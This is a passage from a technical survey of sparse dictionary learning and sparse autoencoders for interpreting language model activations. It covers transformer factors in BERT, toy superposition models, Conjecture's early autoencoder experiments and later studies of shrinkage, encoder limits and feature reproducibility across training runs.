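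With a shared dictionary, factor 30 is the same direction at every layer, so a researcher can directly compare its coefficients at layers 4 and 10. If each layer has its own dictionary, the researcher first has to work out which features correspond. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, note that this is hard to automate. Most later work has nevertheless trained one dictionary per layer. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *RESAE*, say this is still the usual practice and point out that separate dictionaries can use capacity to encode again the information carried forward from earlier layers.

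A drawback of sharing one dictionary is that it assumes a direction has the same meaning at every layer. The architecture does not guarantee this, since a later layer can write new information along a direction that an earlier layer used for something else.

### Learning the factors

Yun and colleagues used the objective given earlier for nonnegative coefficients, but halved the squared error. They tried values of λ from 0.03 to 3 and chose 0.27, which equals 0.54 in the earlier form. In each round of training, they took 200 vectors and found their coefficients with FISTA, which they ran for 1,000 steps to be safe, though it usually converges within 300. They then updated the dictionary with a single step that reduced the squared error. The step size for each factor depended on an estimate of how sharply the error curves in that direction, and no factor could be longer than 1. Training ran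 for 200,000 rounds and took about two days on one Nvidia 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card.

Common words would dominate this procedure if every vector counted equally, so Yun and colleagues weight each vector in the dictionary update by 1/√f, where f is the frequency of its token. Each vector's squared error then has weight 1/f. If "the" is 1,000 times as common as "mind", each occurrence of "the" counts a thousandth as much, and the two words have the same total weight. The weighting does not affect how FISTA finds the coefficients.

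In *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, credwood, who adapted Yun et al.'s code for other models, reports that the code takes vectors from every other layer. This fits the paper, where all the reported results are for even-numbered layers. The code also cuts the text into pieces by length, so the "sentences" are passages that can begin and end mid-sentence.

The paper does not state the size of the dictionary, only that m is typically greater than d, which here would mean more than 768 factors. Lawson and colleagues, however, describe the dictionary as undercomplete, meaning it has fewer features than dimensions. Yun and colleagues put 532 factors online, which agrees with that description, although they may have left some out. If 532 is the full number, every reconstruction lies in a space of at most 532 dimensions, and the dictionary cannot test whether BERT stores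 more features than it has dimensions. The penalty would still influence which directions the dictionary learns.

Yun and colleagues also do not report the reconstruction error or the number of factors active per vector, so we do not know how much of each vector the factors account for.

### The importance score

To find out where in the network a factor is active, Yun and colleagues compute an importance score for each layer, which is the average of the factor's 1,000 largest coefficients at that layer. Plotted against depth, the scores form two kinds of curve. Factors whose scores peak in the early layers and then decline slowly usually stand for one meaning of one word. Factors whose scores rise gradually and peak after layer 6 usually stand for a pattern that involves several words. The individual coordinates of BERT's vectors show no such regularity when scored the same way.

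The curves are fairly smooth. Yun and colleagues conclude that a strong feature from an early layer continues to the final layer with a declining weight, as later layers add more features. BERT's design makes some decline likely, because it normalises the vector after each addition. This keeps the overall scale roughly constant, so an early component tends to shrink as a share of the total.

But the score uses the 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer separately, and these can belong to different tokens. A factor could have a smooth curve even if it were active on one set of words at layer 2 and an entirely different set at layer 8.

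Lawson and colleagues later found roughly this pattern in Pythia models. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of all layers and measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over the layers. Over ten million tokens, the variance in a single feature's layer was typically 54 to 88 percent of the variance for all features together. For a single token, it was only about 1 to 10 percent of the feature's variance over all tokens. Most features were therefore active at different layers for different tokens, but usually at only one layer for any given token. This would be unexpected if features simply carried through the layers, and Lawson and colleagues suggest that the way the model represents information drifts from layer to layer.

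Their result doesn't settle the question for BERT, because their autoencoder kept only the 32 largest coefficients for each vector. A feature whose coefficient was declining could be dropped while it was still present in the vector. Yun and colleagues set no such limit. A direct test would follow a factor's coefficient on the same token through all the layers.

### One word, one meaning

Factor 30 is the best-tested example of a factor that peaks early. At layer 0, the embedding, the words with the highest coefficients are all "left", in several senses, as in a left hand, the left wing of a party, and a man who left his family. At layer 2 most are the verb "left", and at layer 4 all are.

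Yun and colleagues checked this on the Brown corpus, a collection of American English in which people have labelled each word's part of speech. They compared the occurrences of "left" labelled as a verb with all the others. At layer 0, the average coefficient of factor 30 was the same for both groups. A gap appeared at layer 2 and was wider at layer 4, where a single threshold separated the groups almost completely. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether "left" was a verb from this coefficient alone, and compared it with two programs that label parts of speech.

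| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average perceptron tagger | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Factor 30 at layer 4 | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |

Precision is the share of predicted verbs that are verbs, recall is the share of verbs that the method finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The factor and the fine-tuned model perform about equally well. The factor's 0.2-point lead amounts to one or two occurrences, because "left" occurs only a few hundred times in the roughly one million words of the Brown corpus. The comparison also favours the factor, because the other two programs have to label every word in a text, while the regression was fitted to this one word. Still, a direction learned without labels contains nearly all the information needed to tell whether "left" is a verb.

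This is also the best observational evidence in the paper, because the labels came from people who knew nothing about the factor and the test covered every occurrence of "left" in the corpus, whatever its coefficient. It supports a slightly different description from the paper's "leaving, exiting". The top examples at layer 4 include a man who left everything to his son and a story left unfinished, so the factor appears to track "left" as a verb in general.

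Other factors of this kind have weaker support. Yun and colleagues describe factor 33 as the noun "light", the natural agent that makes things visible. One of the three examples in their main table is a light-brown Volkswagen, which they call a rare exception in the published version. Their appendix suggests such exceptions are not rare, since seven of its 15 top examples for the factor do not fit the description. Three are figurative (such as seeing someone "in a sympathetic light"), two refer to a toy company named Early Light, one is "light-brown" and one is "light-industrial". Similarly, the main table explains factor 16 as "park" used as a person's name, but only six of the 15 examples are about a person, and the rest include Linkin Park, South Park and the Central Park Zoo.

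### Patterns across a phrase

For ten factors that peak later, Yun and colleagues examined the 200 words with the highest coefficients at each of four layers and counted how many occurred in a context that fitted the factor's description. These are six of the ten:

| Factor | Description | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | unit conversion in brackets | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
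| 86 | consecutive years naming a football season | 0% | 100% | 85% | 95.5% |
| 102 | African names | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 184 | institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| 195 | lists of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 225 | American places written as "city, state" | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91% | 77.5% |

Factor 13 is active on unit conversions such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". Few linguists would have thought to train a probe for this, so it is a good example of what the method can find without labels. At layers 4 and 6, the top 200 contexts contain other things in brackets, such as issue numbers in journal references or an actor's name after the name of a role, and none contains a conversion. Yun and colleagues interpret this as a gradual development, in which the network first represents brackets and numbers and later combines them.

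The same counts fit a less tidy explanation, in which BERT uses one direction for brackets in the middle layers and for unit conversions near the end. The shared dictionary cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the factor has the same number in both. In either case, a description of the factor written for layer 10 can be wrong for every top example at layer 4.

The percentages measure how many of the top contexts fit a description, but not how many unit conversions in the text activate the factor. The test on "left" measured both. Many of the 200 contexts come from the same passage, so they are not independent. Of the 15 examples in the appendix for "African names", six mention the same man, Mwanga, and some are nearly identical.

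The choice of description matters too. The appendix labels factor 24 "male name", and most of its 15 examples contain one. But seven include "Jr." or "Sr.", and two are about species, the mushroom *Mutinus elegans* and the dinosaur *Camarasaurus grandis*. The factor might therefore respond to something about multi-part names in general.

### Rewriting a sentence

A factor's top examples usually have several things in common, so they aren't enough to choose between such descriptions. Yun and colleagues therefore tested one factor, number 35, which they describe as "consecutive adjectives", by writing new text and measuring the factor's coefficient at a chosen word in layer 8. They started from one of its top examples, a review that calls an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs".

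| Text | Coefficient of factor 35 |
|---|---|
| Original review | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives, such as "annoying" and "boring" | 8.2 |
| A new sentence calling a book "innovative, beautiful and brilliant" | 7.9 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives, such as "smooth" and "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Most of the adjectives replaced by BERT's token for unknown words | 5.3 |
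| An unrelated sentence about balloons in a game | 0 |

Yun and colleagues conclude that the coefficient increases the more closely a text follows the pattern. The drop to zero is less informative than it looks, because the balloon sentence is a separate text that differs from the review in almost every way. Among the edited versions of the review, the lowest coefficient is 5.3, more than half that of the original.

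The order of the scores also raises a problem for the description, because a factor that tracked only consecutive adjectives should score higher on the longer list. The version with neutral adjectives has a full list, "natural, smooth, rock, electronic", and scores 6.2. The version without the first three adjectives has hardly any list left, but it still praises the songs as thrilling and scores 7.8. These results fit a factor that also responds to a reviewer's judgement of a work. Most of the printed top examples for this factor come from reviews, as does the new sentence about the book.

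Two more sentences would have helped to distinguish between these descriptions: a list of adjectives outside a review, such as "a tall, narrow, grey, wooden house", and a review without such a list. The experiment is still a clear improvement on reading examples, because it could have shown the description to be wrong, and to some extent it did.

### Finding the tokens that matter

Some late factors depend on much longer stretches of text. Their importance scores look like those of the phrase-level factors, so Yun and colleagues had to tell the two groups apart by reading examples. To help, they used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a general method for estimating how much each part of an input contributes to an output. They used it to estimate how much each token in a passage contributes to one factor's coefficient at one position.

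LIME first makes many copies of the passage and replaces randomly chosen tokens in each with BERT's token for unknown words. It runs every copy through BERT and records the factor's coefficient. Let hₜ be 1 if token t is intact in a copy and 0 if it is masked. LIME then looks for weights w₁, …, w_T such that

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_T h_T

comes close to the recorded coefficient across all copies, with a small penalty on large weights. Copies with fewer masked tokens count more. Yun and colleagues measure this by the cosine between the list of hₜ values and a list of ones, which is 0.87 if a quarter of the tokens are masked. They run the procedure twice, and the second time they use only the tokens that had the largest weights in the first. A token with a large positive weight is one whose masking tends to lower the coefficient.

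With this method, Yun and colleagues examined factor 322, which is active at the beginning of biographies. The tokens with high weights gave the person's name, date of birth, relatives and career. Separate factors could represent each of these simpler patterns, and Yun and colleagues suggest that the network combines the simpler patterns into the biography pattern.

Factor 297 activates on repeated text. In one of its top contexts, the song title "Can't Get You Out of My Head" occurs twice, and in another, a phrase about airline passengers and the Star Alliance occurs three times. The repeated words differ between passages, so the factor cannot represent a particular word or topic. Yun and colleagues suggest that BERT detects when two vectors at layer 10 are nearly identical, whatever they represent. They did not test this, but one could do so by replacing one of the two song titles with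 a different one, which should lower the factor's coefficient, and then replacing both with the same new title, which should restore it.

LIME cannot replace that test, because its weights describe poorly how tokens work together. Suppose a factor has a coefficient of 8 if two tokens are both present, and 0 otherwise. If the four combinations of masked and intact tokens are equally common, a linear fit with a constant term gives each token a weight of 4. The fit gives the same weights if either token alone is enough for a coefficient of 8. The weights therefore don't show whether the factor needs both tokens or just one, which matters for a repetition detector because one copy of a phrase should not be enough to activate it.

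There is also no baseline for how often ordinary text would fit the description. The contexts for factor 297 are long passages that resemble encyclopedia articles. Most such articles repeat the name of their subject, so a reader who looks for repetition will often find some.

### Patterns in random directions

In the published version of the paper, Yun and colleagues acknowledge a risk of "cherry-picking" and offer as a remedy the online collection, where readers can look up any factor. But in the paper and its appendix they describe only about 25 factors, which they chose themselves, and they do not estimate how many of the others have a clear meaning. They also do not compare the factors with directions that did not come from a dictionary.

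*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021), a study of the same BERT model, shows why that comparison matters. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues represented each sentence by the last-layer vector of a special token at its start. They picked neurons (here, single coordinates of the vector) and random directions, and found the ten sentences furthest along each one. Two people then looked for a pattern in each set of ten, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw.

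| Set of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Randomly drawn sentences | 29 | 14% |

A direction chosen at random therefore looked as meaningful as a neuron. The patterns also changed with the collection of text. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates, and in novels they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card. Across four collections of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

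Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to how BERT's vectors are arranged. Similar sentences have vectors that lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction often come from one cluster and resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the cluster at the far end differs from one collection to another. They also found some directions with a more stable meaning, along which certain words became steadily more or less common in all four collections, but the top ten sentences were a poor way to identify these directions.

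The study's findings do not apply directly to transformer factors. It used one vector per sentence instead of one per token, and it ranked sentences by their dot product with a direction, not by a sparse coefficient. Its annotators also needed only three of ten sentences to share a property, while many of the factors in Yun and colleagues' table match more than 95 percent of 200 contexts. But clustering could produce high percentages for single tokens too. Vectors for the same word in similar contexts probably lie close together, so the top 200 contexts for a random direction might also have an obvious common theme. Testing this would require the same people to describe the top 200 contexts for random directions and count the matches in the same way.

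Another concern is that a factor's top examples depend on the text they are drawn from. The printed contexts for nearly all the factors read like encyclopedia articles, many of them about storms, warships, pop albums and football seasons. A factor whose top examples there are football seasons could have quite different ones in novels or emails. This concern applies less to the result for "left", which comes from the Brown corpus, a different collection that includes fiction and newspapers.

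### The missing test of effects

Yun and colleagues masked tokens and rewrote sentences, which shows what makes a factor active. They did not intervene on the factors themselves, so their experiments don't show how a factor affects BERT's output. Factor 30 could identify nearly every use of "left" as a verb and still have no effect on how BERT predicts a masked word in the same sentence, for example if later layers read the same information from other directions.

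One could test this by ablating factor 30 on the word "left" at layer 4 and checking whether BERT's predictions for a nearby masked word change. The control would be to subtract a random vector of the same length. Cunningham and colleagues later ran ablations on Pythia and also compared the interpretability of their features with that of random directions.

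## The first sparse autoencoders on model activations, 2022 to mid-2023

Yun and colleagues used FISTA to find the coefficients of BERT's activation vectors. The next researchers to decompose language model activations used sparse autoencoders instead. They first tried the method on artificial data, where they knew the right directions. They expected more directions than dimensions because of an experiment led by Anthropic on networks small enough to analyse fully.

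### Superposition in a small network

In d dimensions, at most d directions can all be at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d. A network could use such directions to store more than d features. These features would interfere with each other. When one is active, the activation vector also points slightly along others, as if they were weakly active too. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this interference does little harm when features are sparse, because two overlapping features are then seldom active together, and a nonlinear function such as ReLU can remove a small false signal.

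To test this, they trained a network to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. In the notation used here, the values are a, the compressed vector is x = Da, and the output is ReLU(Dᵀx + b). The network learns both b and D, including the lengths of D's columns. Each value was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise fell anywhere between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error, with more weight on some features than on others.

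With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were active less often. When they were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in five dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions followed the same pattern. A version without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

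The case of two features and one dimension shows why sparsity matters. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active independently with probability p. If the network stores only the first and always outputs the average value for the second, its expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. It can also store the two as +1 and −1. When only one is active, ReLU removes the negative signal, and the network recovers both values exactly. It makes errors only when both are active, and its expected loss is p²/3.

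With p = 0.1, the loss is 0.031 if the dimension stores one feature and 0.003 if it stores both. With p = 1, the losses are 0.083 and 0.333, so sharing the dimension is worse. The two losses are equal at p = 4/7. The best arrangement also changed abruptly in the trained networks as Elhage and colleagues varied the features' sparsity and relative importance.

The experiment shows that training can produce superposition. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the researchers chose independent sparse features as inputs and trained the network only to recover them. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

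### Recovering 512 known directions

If activation vectors are sums of this kind, a researcher faces the reverse problem, which is to find D from examples of x alone. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried to solve it with a sparse autoencoder in Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. (Conjecture is an AI safety company where all three worked at the time.)

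The researchers generated 512 random directions of length 1 in 256 dimensions and built about 15 million vectors from them, each a weighted sum of five directions on average. Features in a real network probably differ in frequency and tend to occur together, so the researchers gave the artificial features both properties. For each vector, they sampled one number per direction from a correlated normal distribution and converted it to a probability. They made these probabilities fall exponentially from the first direction to the last, then rescaled them to keep the average at five active directions. They used the resulting probabilities to choose the active directions at random and gave each one a random positive weight.

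The autoencoder had a ReLU encoder and features of length 1. Its loss was the squared error plus an L1 penalty, so the loss did not directly reward finding the original directions.

To measure recovery, the researchers used the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. For each true direction gᵢ, it takes the highest cosine with any learned feature, then averages over the true directions:

MMCS = (1/512) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, fⱼ).

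A score of 1 means that the dictionary contains every true direction, while a dictionary of 512 random directions would score about 0.19. The score depends only on the learned feature that best matches each true direction, so duplicates and spurious features do not lower it.

The autoencoder recovered the directions for penalties between about 0.03 and 0.3. If the penalty was too low, the autoencoder could reconstruct the vectors well using the wrong directions, so a low reconstruction error did not show that it had found the right ones. It also recovered nearly all the directions when the dictionary was one to eight times the true size, although MMCS does not measure what the surplus features represented.

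The success slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought an autoencoder might reconstruct the data well without finding its components. The uniqueness theorems make it less surprising, since with only five active features out of 512, random directions seldom overlap enough to be confused with one another.

Larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, so the researchers had to search over both settings together. This was probably at least partly because they divided the L1 penalty by the number of features in the dictionary, a choice Sharkey later called "pretty silly". Doubling the dictionary then halved the penalty on each coefficient. The division also means that the range from 0.03 to 0.3 is not comparable with values of λ in other studies.

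### Choosing settings without the answer

Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so MMCS with them can't be computed. The researchers therefore looked in the toy data for other signs of good settings.

Dead units, which are never active, were rare when the dictionary had at most 512 features. They appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too high, presumably because the extra units had nothing left to reconstruct. A researcher could therefore enlarge the dictionary until dead units appeared.

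The losses also indicated when recovery was good. As the penalty increased, the reconstruction error stayed nearly constant over a range of penalty values and then jumped. The L1 part of the loss had a similar flat range, and recovery was good where the two ranges overlapped.

The researchers also used MMCS to compare learned dictionaries with larger ones trained with the same penalty. They reasoned that dictionaries that agree should be correct, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but has "only one way to be right". In the toy data, agreement was high near the right settings, but the highest value in the published plot appears to be at half the true number of features. A dictionary that is too small may learn only the most common features, as Peng and colleagues later proved under certain conditions. It would then agree well with larger dictionaries despite being incomplete.

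The researchers next trained autoencoders on the MLP activations of a small language model. It had six layers, 31 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and they had trained it on Wikipedia. The results for its second layer were typical:

| Sign | Toy data | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dead units | appear when the dictionary is too large | none, even in the largest dictionaries |
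| Losses | clear flat range at the right penalties | sharp drop near 1,000 features, flat near 32,000, no clear peak |
| Agreement between sizes | high near the right settings | low, with a faint rise |

Taken at face value, the lack of dead units meant that the model stored more than 100,000 features, or about 390 for each dimension of its residual stream. The other two signs did not support that number. Extra units can also stay active when there are no more features to discover. If the data contain noise or vary continuously, there is always something left to reconstruct, and Dorrell's analysis implies that a large enough dictionary would have a separate feature for nearly every data point.

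Conjecture's report called the evidence for 100,000 features very weak, but Sharkey later regretted giving a number at all because many people read too much into it. He also came to strongly suspect that the language model autoencoders had not trained for long enough. The report had listed this among several possible explanations, along with noise, dictionaries that were too small, and toy data with too little superposition. It also noted that MLP activations are mostly positive, while the random directions in the toy data had as many negative entries as positive.

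In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge repeated the comparison with a much smaller language model, whose residual stream had 16 dimensions. They made the toy data harder by using eight times as many features as dimensions, and they made the features' frequencies follow a power law. Their slides in *Minor sparse coding update* reported more promising results and described 31 randomly chosen features. Some were clear, such as those for Greek letters, full stops after "Mr" or "Dr", and the "'t" in contractions. The researchers marked six as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, and several others combined unrelated things. One, for example, was active on both "parking" and "Im".

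A random sample is better evidence than a few chosen examples, but Sharkey and colleagues had not yet compared the features with neurons or random directions. They listed that comparison as a next step.

By June 2023, Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had replicated the toy result. A third replication came with public code, which others needed because Conjecture's code was proprietary. Pierre Peigné found that initializing the autoencoder's weights with data points made early learning much faster, though full recovery took about as long as before. Sharkey later supervised the work of Cunningham and colleagues.

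### Shrunken coefficients

As the example with three directions showed, the L1 penalty makes the coefficients too small, even after perfect training. Sharkey pointed this out in a comment on the Conjecture report, and another commenter replied with an example. Suppose that a feature's right coefficient is 2 and the penalty has a weight of 1. The autoencoder then minimises

(2 − u)² + u.

The derivative is −2(2 − u) + 1, which is zero at u = 1.5. The loss there is 1.75, lower than the loss of 2 at the correct answer, u = 2.

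In general, if the right coefficient of a single feature is c, the loss is lowest at c − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. Weak features therefore lose a larger share of their coefficients. With λ = 1, a coefficient of 10 shrinks by 5 percent, one of 0.6 shrinks by 83 percent, and one of 0.5 or less becomes zero.

Shrinkage does not necessarily change a feature's direction, so MMCS can be 1 even when every coefficient is wrong. Shrinkage matters more for interventions. If a vector contains 2f and the autoencoder gives f a coefficient of 1.5, ablating the feature leaves 0.5f. The network might still respond to this remainder, and the researcher would then underestimate the feature's effect.

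One remedy is to use the penalty only to select the active features, then refit their coefficients without it. Later autoencoders often avoid the problem by limiting the number of active features directly.

### What a single pass misses

A sparse autoencoder can also get the coefficients wrong because its encoder is too simple. For example, with the three directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ at 120 degrees, each vector in the plane has only one nonnegative code with at most two active features. The right weight on f₁ is x₁ + x₂/√3 for a vector x = (x₁, x₂) between f₁ and f₂, and x₁ − x₂/√3 for one between f₁ and f₃. An encoder unit computes ReLU(w·x + b), which is the same linear function wherever the unit is active, so no choice of w and b gives the right weight in both sectors.

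O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version of this result. If a dictionary is overcomplete and vectors can have any combination of up to K active features, with K at least 2, no encoder of this form can find the right code for every vector, even when the codes are sparse enough for an ideal method to recover them. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap because the encoder learns one fixed rule for all inputs instead of solving a new problem for each. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return the best code for every input.

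The theorem does not give the size of the errors, so O'Neill and colleagues measured them on data generated from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. They matched learned features to true ones and averaged the absolute correlations between their coefficients. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding scored over 10 percent higher than the autoencoder, and its dictionary was also about 10 percent better. The true coefficients came from a normal distribution, so half were negative. A ReLU encoder cannot output negative numbers, so some of the difference may come from the ReLU rather than the single pass.

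O'Neill and colleagues then used three methods to train dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 features for 768 dimensions. The first was an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the second added a hidden layer to the encoder, and the third found the coefficients in 100 iterative steps. GPT-4o wrote a description of each of 500 features per method, then used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature.

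| Method | Reconstruction error | Active features per token | Median F1 of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with an extra layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | 19 | about 0.6 |

The encoder with an extra layer did better than the ordinary autoencoder in every column. Iterative coding used the fewest features when O'Neill and colleagues counted values below 0.00001 as zero, but it had the highest error, and its features were no easier to describe than the autoencoder's. They attribute this to poor tuning of their iterative method. The experiment supports more flexible encoders but does not show that iterative inference finds more meaningful features in a language model.

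### Runs that differ only in their starting weights

If only the right dictionary recurs, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two such autoencoders on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and saw eight billion tokens in the same order.

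MMCS can match several features of one dictionary to the same feature of the other, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They matched the dictionary directions and the encoder weights separately. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

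The two autoencoders shared only 42 percent of their features. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more, about 35 percent of the features in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30 percent. The matching method hardly affected these results, because most features' one-to-one match was also their nearest neighbour.

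One feature that appeared in only one run was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Features shared across runs had better descriptions on average, but a single run can evidently miss features that people would find interpretable.

Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. In the toy data, by contrast, dictionaries up to eight times the right size still contained nearly all the true directions. Although an L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients, autoencoders trained with one in these experiments learned more reproducible directions than those that kept a fixed number of the largest coefficients, even at the same level of sparsity.

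Sharkey's suspicion about undertraining fits later evidence from Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on different amounts of data from Google's Gemma-2-2B and compared the features with those from a run on 500 million tokens. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature.

| Training tokens | Shared, L1 penalty | Shared, limit on active features |
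|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

By 25 million tokens, the reconstructions were already about as good as those of the full run. An autoencoder's features can therefore still be changing when its loss has almost stopped improving. In two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues show, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights, so runs with different starting weights might agree even less.

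Paulo and Belrose found only 42 percent overlap after eight billion tokens, so more data cannot be the whole answer. Ghosh and colleagues cite another explanation from a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which the features that changed between runs contributed little to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and lay in small subspaces that did recur. Two runs may therefore learn the same subspace but different directions within it. If so, subspaces would be more reliable to study than individual features.

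### Dictionaries of different sizes

Agreement between runs would not prove that a dictionary is right, either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features. Between dictionaries of the same size, 94 percent of the features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7. By this standard the dictionaries were highly reproducible, though the test is looser than the one Paulo and Belrose used, since it ignores the encoder and allows several features to share a match.

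Dictionaries of different sizes nevertheless contained different features. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768. One of these 657 features was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Two reproducible dictionaries with different features cannot both be the complete list of the model's features, so reproducibility alone is not enough to identify the right one.

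To find out what the larger dictionaries added, Leask and colleagues moved features one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Features with no close match in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. Adding all such features from the 1,536-feature dictionary to the 768-feature one reduced the error by almost 10 percent. Features with a close match usually increased the error, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice.

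Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape, using two at a time. A larger dictionary can have one feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features for the same reason it favoured double bars in Hoyer's experiment.

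To test whether large dictionaries contain such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary. This autoencoder described each direction as a sum of about four directions from a new list of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, combined features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a direction's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right direction from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

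However, the components accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes the "Einstein" direction may be specific to it. Leask and colleagues analysed only the geometry of the dictionary, so the decomposition does not show whether GPT-2 uses the direction as a unit or uses its components separately. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task.

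### Attempts to make runs agree

Conjecture's report suggested training several dictionaries and averaging their most similar features. According to Paulo and Belrose, Luke Marks and colleagues jointly trained autoencoders with different starting weights in 2024, forcing their features to align. This can improve the autoencoders, but their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the features are real.

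Nelson and colleagues instead changed the autoencoder to remove three possible causes of disagreement. They allowed negative coefficients, so the dictionary would not need two opposite features for one axis. They added a penalty on overlap between features that are active, or nearly active, on the same input. They also replaced the single-pass encoder with a five-step encoder that can correct for overlaps, similar to the network Gregor and LeCun proposed in 2010.

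Nelson and colleagues tested the changes on activations from Pythia-160M and on artificial data with the same number of dimensions, built from 4,096 random directions. They matched the dictionaries of two runs, then measured how much the sets of active features overlapped. The table converts their measure to the approximate number of active features, out of 40, that two runs shared.

| Autoencoder | Error, artificial data | In common | Error, Pythia | In common |
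|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.447 | 8 | 0.166 | 23 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.318 | 26 | 0.177 | 31 |
| Also with overlap penalty | 0.318 | 26 | 0.179 | 28 |
| Also with five-step encoder | 0.001 | 40 | 0.148 | 22 |

On the artificial data, the three changes together made the runs almost identical. The standard autoencoder was at a disadvantage there because it could produce only positive coefficients, while the true ones were negative as often as positive. The five-step encoder made the largest difference, which fits the proof by O'Neill and colleagues that a single pass is not enough.

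On Pythia, allowing negative coefficients helped most, and the overlap penalty undid some of the gain. The five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but the least agreement. Nelson and colleagues also recomputed the coefficients for the standard runs' dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit, an iterative method. The two runs then shared only about 21 active features, fewer than with their own encoders. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement comes mainly from training, which can produce different dictionaries with similarly low error, although the dictionaries may also be too small for the data.

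## Cunningham et al. 2023: training the dictionaries and scoring their features

Conjecture's researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on language models but had not compared the learned directions with any others. Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, made that comparison in 2023 using an automatic interpretability score. Robert Huben is the first author of the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, so some later papers cite the work as Huben et al.

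### The autoencoder and the reasons for its design

In the notation used here, the network computes the coefficients and the reconstruction x̂ as

a = ReLU(Dᵀx + b) and x̂ = Da,

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_m).

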